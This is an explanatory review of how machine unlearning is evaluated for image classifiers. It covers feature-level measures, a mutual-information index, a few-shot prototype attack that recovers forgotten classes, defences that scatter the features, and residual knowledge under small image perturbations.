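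The new head recognised at most 41% of these images when it used the retrained model's features, but more than 82% when it used features from either the network fine-tuned on random labels or SalUn. In plots of the features, the forgotten class was scattered in the retrained model, but after random labelling or SalUn it still formed a compact cluster, much as it had in the original network.

The training settings may explain part of this result. According to the 2024 version of the paper, Jeon and colleagues ran random labelling with retain data for seven epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, ten thousand times lower than in the original training. They chose settings for the best forgetting and test accuracy, so the search did not favour settings that changed the features. However, the cluster also remained after SalUn, which used a learning rate fifty times higher than random labelling did,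 so the low learning rate is probably not the whole explanation.

Relabelling may itself cause the network to keep recognising the class. When randomly labelled automobiles are mixed with retain data, the network has to give automobiles nearly uniform outputs while still confidently labelling trucks "truck". It can do this only if its features still separate the two. Labelling every automobile "truck" would remove the need to separate them, though it would not necessarily erase a distinction the network has already learnt.

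### Measuring the information in the layers

Jeon and colleagues also propose a measure of how much the intermediate layers reveal about the forgotten class. Let Y be 1 for an image of that class and 0 for any other image, and let Z be the features at some layer. The mutual information between them is

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before seeing the features and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. It is zero if the features give no clue to whether an image shows an automobile, and equals H(Y) if they settle the question.

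Nobody can calculate this quantity exactly for a deep network, so the researchers estimate it by training:

1. Freeze the network up to the chosen layer.
2. Give the later layers new random weights, and add a layer that turns their output into a vector f(Z).
3. Create two trainable vectors, g(1) for the forgotten class and g(0) for the kept classes.
4. Train f and g so that f(Z) has a large dot product with the correct one of the two vectors.

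The training maximises the average over a batch of

log [ exp(f(Z) · g(Y)) / mean of exp(f(Z) · g(Y′)) ]

where the mean runs over the values Y′ of all the images in the batch. The highest value it reaches is the estimate of the mutual information.

The information difference index compares these estimates for the unlearned network (u), the retrained one (r) and the original (o), summed over layers:

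IDI = Σ [I(Zᵤ; Y) − I(Zᵣ; Y)] / Σ [I(Zₒ; Y) − I(Zᵣ; Y)]

An index of 0 means the layers reveal as much as those of the retrained model, and 1 means they reveal as much as those of the original. For example, if the sums are 0.86 for the original, 0.72 for the retrained model and 0.83 for the unlearned one, the index is 0.11/0.14, or about 0.79. In practice the sum covers only the last few blocks of layers, because the earlier ones hardly differ between the original and the retrained model.

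The table gives the index for three data sets. ImageNet-1K has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. COLA is Jeon and colleagues' own unlearning method.

| Method | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class | ImageNet-1K, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.830 | 0.467 | 1.002 |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 0.529 | 0.343 |
| Fine-tuning on retain data | 0.671 | 0.610 | 0.102 |
| COLA | 0.010 | −0.037 | 0.040 |

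On ImageNet-1K, a network fine-tuned on random labels recognised only 0.04% of the forgotten training images, yet its layers held as much information about the classes as the original network's did. A network treated with SalUn still recognised about 10% of the forgotten images but had a much lower index. Forget accuracy and the index can therefore rank two methods in opposite orders.

A developer without a retrained model can use another unlearned network as the reference. This changes the index, sometimes considerably. For random labels on CIFAR-100, Jeon and colleagues obtained values between 0.291 and 0.563 with four different references. The ranking of the methods stays the same because changing the reference only shifts and rescales the index.

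An attack on the network's internal activations gives some evidence that relabelling keeps the class distinct. On CIFAR-100, the attack identified the forgotten images with 93.20% success after random labelling, compared with 53.13% for the original network and 52.87% for the retrained one. Relabelling seems to have made the images stand out more than before. Jeon and colleagues consider this kind of attack unstable, partly because an untrained network scored 53.20%, about the same as the retrained one. But the forty-point difference is much larger than the variation between their runs.

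### Restoring recognition from five images

Ha and colleagues found a way to restore a forgotten class without any training. Their Prototypical Relearning Attack uses a few images of the class to write new weights for its output in the head:

1. Run the images through the unlearned network's feature extractor and average their feature vectors. The average is the prototype p.
2. Divide p by its length to get the new weights ŵ = p/‖p‖, with a constant of zero.
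3. Blend these with the existing weights of the forgotten class: w* = αŵ + (1 − α)w. Do the same for the constant.
4. Choose α between 0 and 1 so that training accuracy on the kept classes falls by no more than one percentage point and the owner is unlikely to notice.

The class's new logit is large for any image whose features point in roughly the same direction as the prototype. If the forgotten images still cluster, a few are enough to find that direction.

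The attacker must be able to read the network's features and replace weights in its head, which rules out outsiders who can only submit images and read the outputs. Ha and colleagues consider an attacker with full access, often the company that runs the service, who could collect photographs of a person from social media after honouring that person's deletion request.

The following table shows how much of the forget set the networks recognised after an attack with five images per class. The figures are averages over three runs, on training images. Ha and colleagues report that even one image can be enough.

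| Model | CIFAR-10, one class (%) | CIFAR-100, ten classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Retrained | 58.70 | 44.58 |
| Random labels | 64.08 | 30.18 |
| Boundary Shrink | 72.96 | 8.84 |
| Boundary Expanding | 99.98 | 100.00 |
| SalUn | 95.34 | 11.70 |
| DELETE | 83.84 | 31.72 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack raised accuracy on the forgotten class from 0.84% to 64.08% after random labelling, and from 3.82% to 72.96% after Boundary Shrink. The higher figure for Boundary Shrink fits the warning that very similar replacement labels let the images stay close to where they were. After Boundary Expanding, the attack recovered almost the whole class, which supports Zhou and colleagues' view of that method better than their own frozen-head test does.

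On CIFAR-100, random labels and Boundary Shrink had damaged the networks so badly that their features were of little use for recognising anything. The low figures are therefore not a sign of better forgetting.

Fine-tuning on a few images from the forgotten class is a more familiar way to restore it, but one epoch brought back little in these experiments. Boundary Shrink was a partial exception, but there the fine-tuning also seriously damaged the network's general accuracy. A developer who tried only this attack could wrongly conclude that the class was gone.

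### Recovery that does not come from memory

The main objection to treating recovery as evidence of memory comes from the retrained model, which had never trained on the forgotten class but could recognise 58.70% of it when given five images. Features learnt from trucks and ships, such as wheels and metal panels, also describe automobiles, so automobile images may cluster together in a network that has never trained on them. The attack's use of averages comes from few-shot learning, which studies how to recognise new classes from a handful of examples.

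The effect is even stronger for faces. When Ha and colleagues retrained their face-recognition network without the 500 people to be forgotten, the attack still recognised 78.90% of those people's pictures. A good face-recognition network learns to compare faces in general, and deleting one person's photographs does not remove that ability. The attacker also supplies the photographs and knows whose they are, so the attack can succeed even if the network has kept no record of the person.

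The information index also indicates that most of what these layers reveal about the forgotten class comes from training on the other classes. On CIFAR-10, an untrained network scores −1.281, the retrained model scores 0 and the original scores 1, so training on the other nine classes accounts for more than half of the distance from the untrained network to the original. On CIFAR-100, where the untrained network scores −2.955, the share is about three quarters.

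Recovery is evidence of memory only to the extent that it exceeds the retrained model's. The two main experiments on random labels gave different results for this excess. In Jeon and colleagues' test with a new head, the model fine-tuned on random labels exceeded the retrained model by more than 40 points. In Ha and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, the difference was only about 5 points.

Several differences could account for this. A head trained on about 100 images of the class can find finer distinctions than an average of five images can. Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned gently and included retain data, and their network kept a test accuracy of 95.66%. Ha and colleagues fine-tuned on the forget set alone, which somewhat lowered accuracy on the kept classes. Preserving accuracy on the kept classes may also preserve information in the features about the forgotten class.

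Other methods left clearer evidence of memory under the prototype attack. When α is 1, the prototype completely replaces the forgotten class's old weights, so the result depends on the features and the rest of the head. Recovery at this setting was 58.70% for the retrained model, 90.92% for DELETE and 97.42% for SalUn. The attack on the retrained model might have recovered more if α could go above 1, since accuracy on the kept classes had fallen by only 0.14 points.

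The studies treat this baseline differently. Jeon and colleagues build it into their index. Ha and colleagues report it for the prototype attack but reject it as the standard because they want to prevent any recovery of a class, whatever makes it possible. Zhou and colleagues include a retrained model in the frozen-head test but do not try to recover anything in that test. Graves and colleagues compare their inversion images only with those from continued training, so it is unclear what images a model retrained from scratch would have produced.

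### Scattering the features

If the attack depends on a cluster, breaking up the cluster should stop it. The scattering term in Ha and colleagues' method, Spotter, does this by lowering the average cosine similarity between pairs of forgotten images:

S = average over pairs i ≠ j of e(xᵢ) · e(xⱼ) / (‖e(xᵢ)‖ ‖e(xⱼ)‖)

If every feature vector is scaled to length 1, the average of all n vectors has squared length 1/n + (1 − 1/n)S, where S is the mean cosine similarity between pairs of different vectors. When S is close to 1, the vectors point in nearly the same direction and their average has a length close to 1. With 5,000 images and S equal to zero, the length is only about 0.014, so there is hardly any common direction for an attacker to find.

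The term was very effective against the attack. When SalUn used both of Spotter's extra terms, recovery on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.34% to 0.34%. As a harder test, Ha and colleagues repeated the attack on this network 500 times for each number of images they tried. The best recovery was 0.76% with one image, 1.32% with five, 1.38% with ten and 2.26% with a hundred.

Adding scattering alone to SalUn lowered test accuracy on the kept classes from 89.09% to 86.18%. Also training on altered images, as Spotter does to protect the kept classes, raised that accuracy to as much as 93.37% while recovery stayed near zero.

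The network may still hold information about a class even if the average of the class's feature vectors is useless for identifying it. Suppose half the automobiles have the feature vector (3, 0), the other half have (−3, 0), and all other images have a first number close to zero. The average for automobiles is then (0, 0), but a rule that checks whether the first number is far from zero would find every automobile. A small new network trained on the features could learn such a rule. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not cover attackers who adapt to the defence.

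With its scattering term at full strength, Spotter also reduced recovery on CIFAR-10 to 0.24%, far below the retrained model's 58.70%. This is useful if the aim is to keep the class unrecognisable, but it is over-unlearning if the aim is a network that resembles one never trained on the data, and the unusual scatter could reveal which class was removed. At a tenth of that strength, recovery was 62.12% on CIFAR-10, close to the retrained model's, but 88.32% on CIFAR-100, about twice the retrained figure.

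COLA avoids scattering the forgotten features, which Jeon and colleagues think could harm the network. It trains only on retain data and pulls the images of each kept class into a tight cluster. As these clusters shrink, the forgotten images tend to fall into them, because nothing in the training keeps them out. Ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set then realigns the whole network. The method scored close to zero on the index for all three data sets, but it needs the retain data, which a developer may no longer have.

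### Slightly altered images

An unlearned network may misclassify the exact images in the forget set but still recognise slightly different versions of them. Hsu and colleagues call this residual knowledge and measure it against a retrained model. For a forget-set image x with true label y, they define

r(x) = Pr[unlearned model labels x′ as y] / Pr[retrained model labels x′ as y]

where x′ is a randomly altered copy of x within a small distance τ. To estimate the ratio, they generate many such copies and count how often each model gives the true label. If the unlearned model recognises 30 of 100 copies and the retrained model 20, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model has kept something that retraining would have removed. On CIFAR-10, with changes of about 0.03, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge.

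The main experiments remove half of one class, and the ratio makes sense there. It is undefined when the whole class is removed, because a model retrained without automobiles should never answer "automobile", which makes the denominator zero. For whole classes, a developer could report only how often the unlearned network recognises the altered copies, since the retrained model's rate is zero.

The ratio can mislead even for half a class, because Hsu and colleagues average it over images. If one image has a ratio of 10 and nine others have 0.5, the average is 1.45, although the unlearned model does worse than the retrained one on nine images out of ten.

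They also prove that some disagreement between the two models is inevitable, but the guarantee is weak. The proof assumes the standard condition that the probability of any outcome differs between unlearning and retraining by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small amount δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the guaranteed minimum probability of disagreement is at most about 0.00003. The proof also assumes that the two models already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. The measurements on real images are better evidence of a practical problem.

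The main comparison has no figures for random labels. Hsu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that gradient ascent amounts to learning from random labels, but the two losses behave differently, so results for one do not carry over to the other. Gradient ascent is still an example of forgetting that affects little more than the outputs. It made the network misclassify far more of the removed images than retraining did, yet one epoch of further training brought the loss on those images back to about its original level, while the retrained model needed about 17 epochs.

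Hsu and colleagues' method, RURK, aims to remove residual knowledge by fine-tuning the network on the retain set while raising the loss on altered copies of the forgotten images. It again forgets more than retraining would. The network misclassified 14.63% of the removed images, compared with 9.47% for the retrained model, and still had not relearnt them after 30 epochs.
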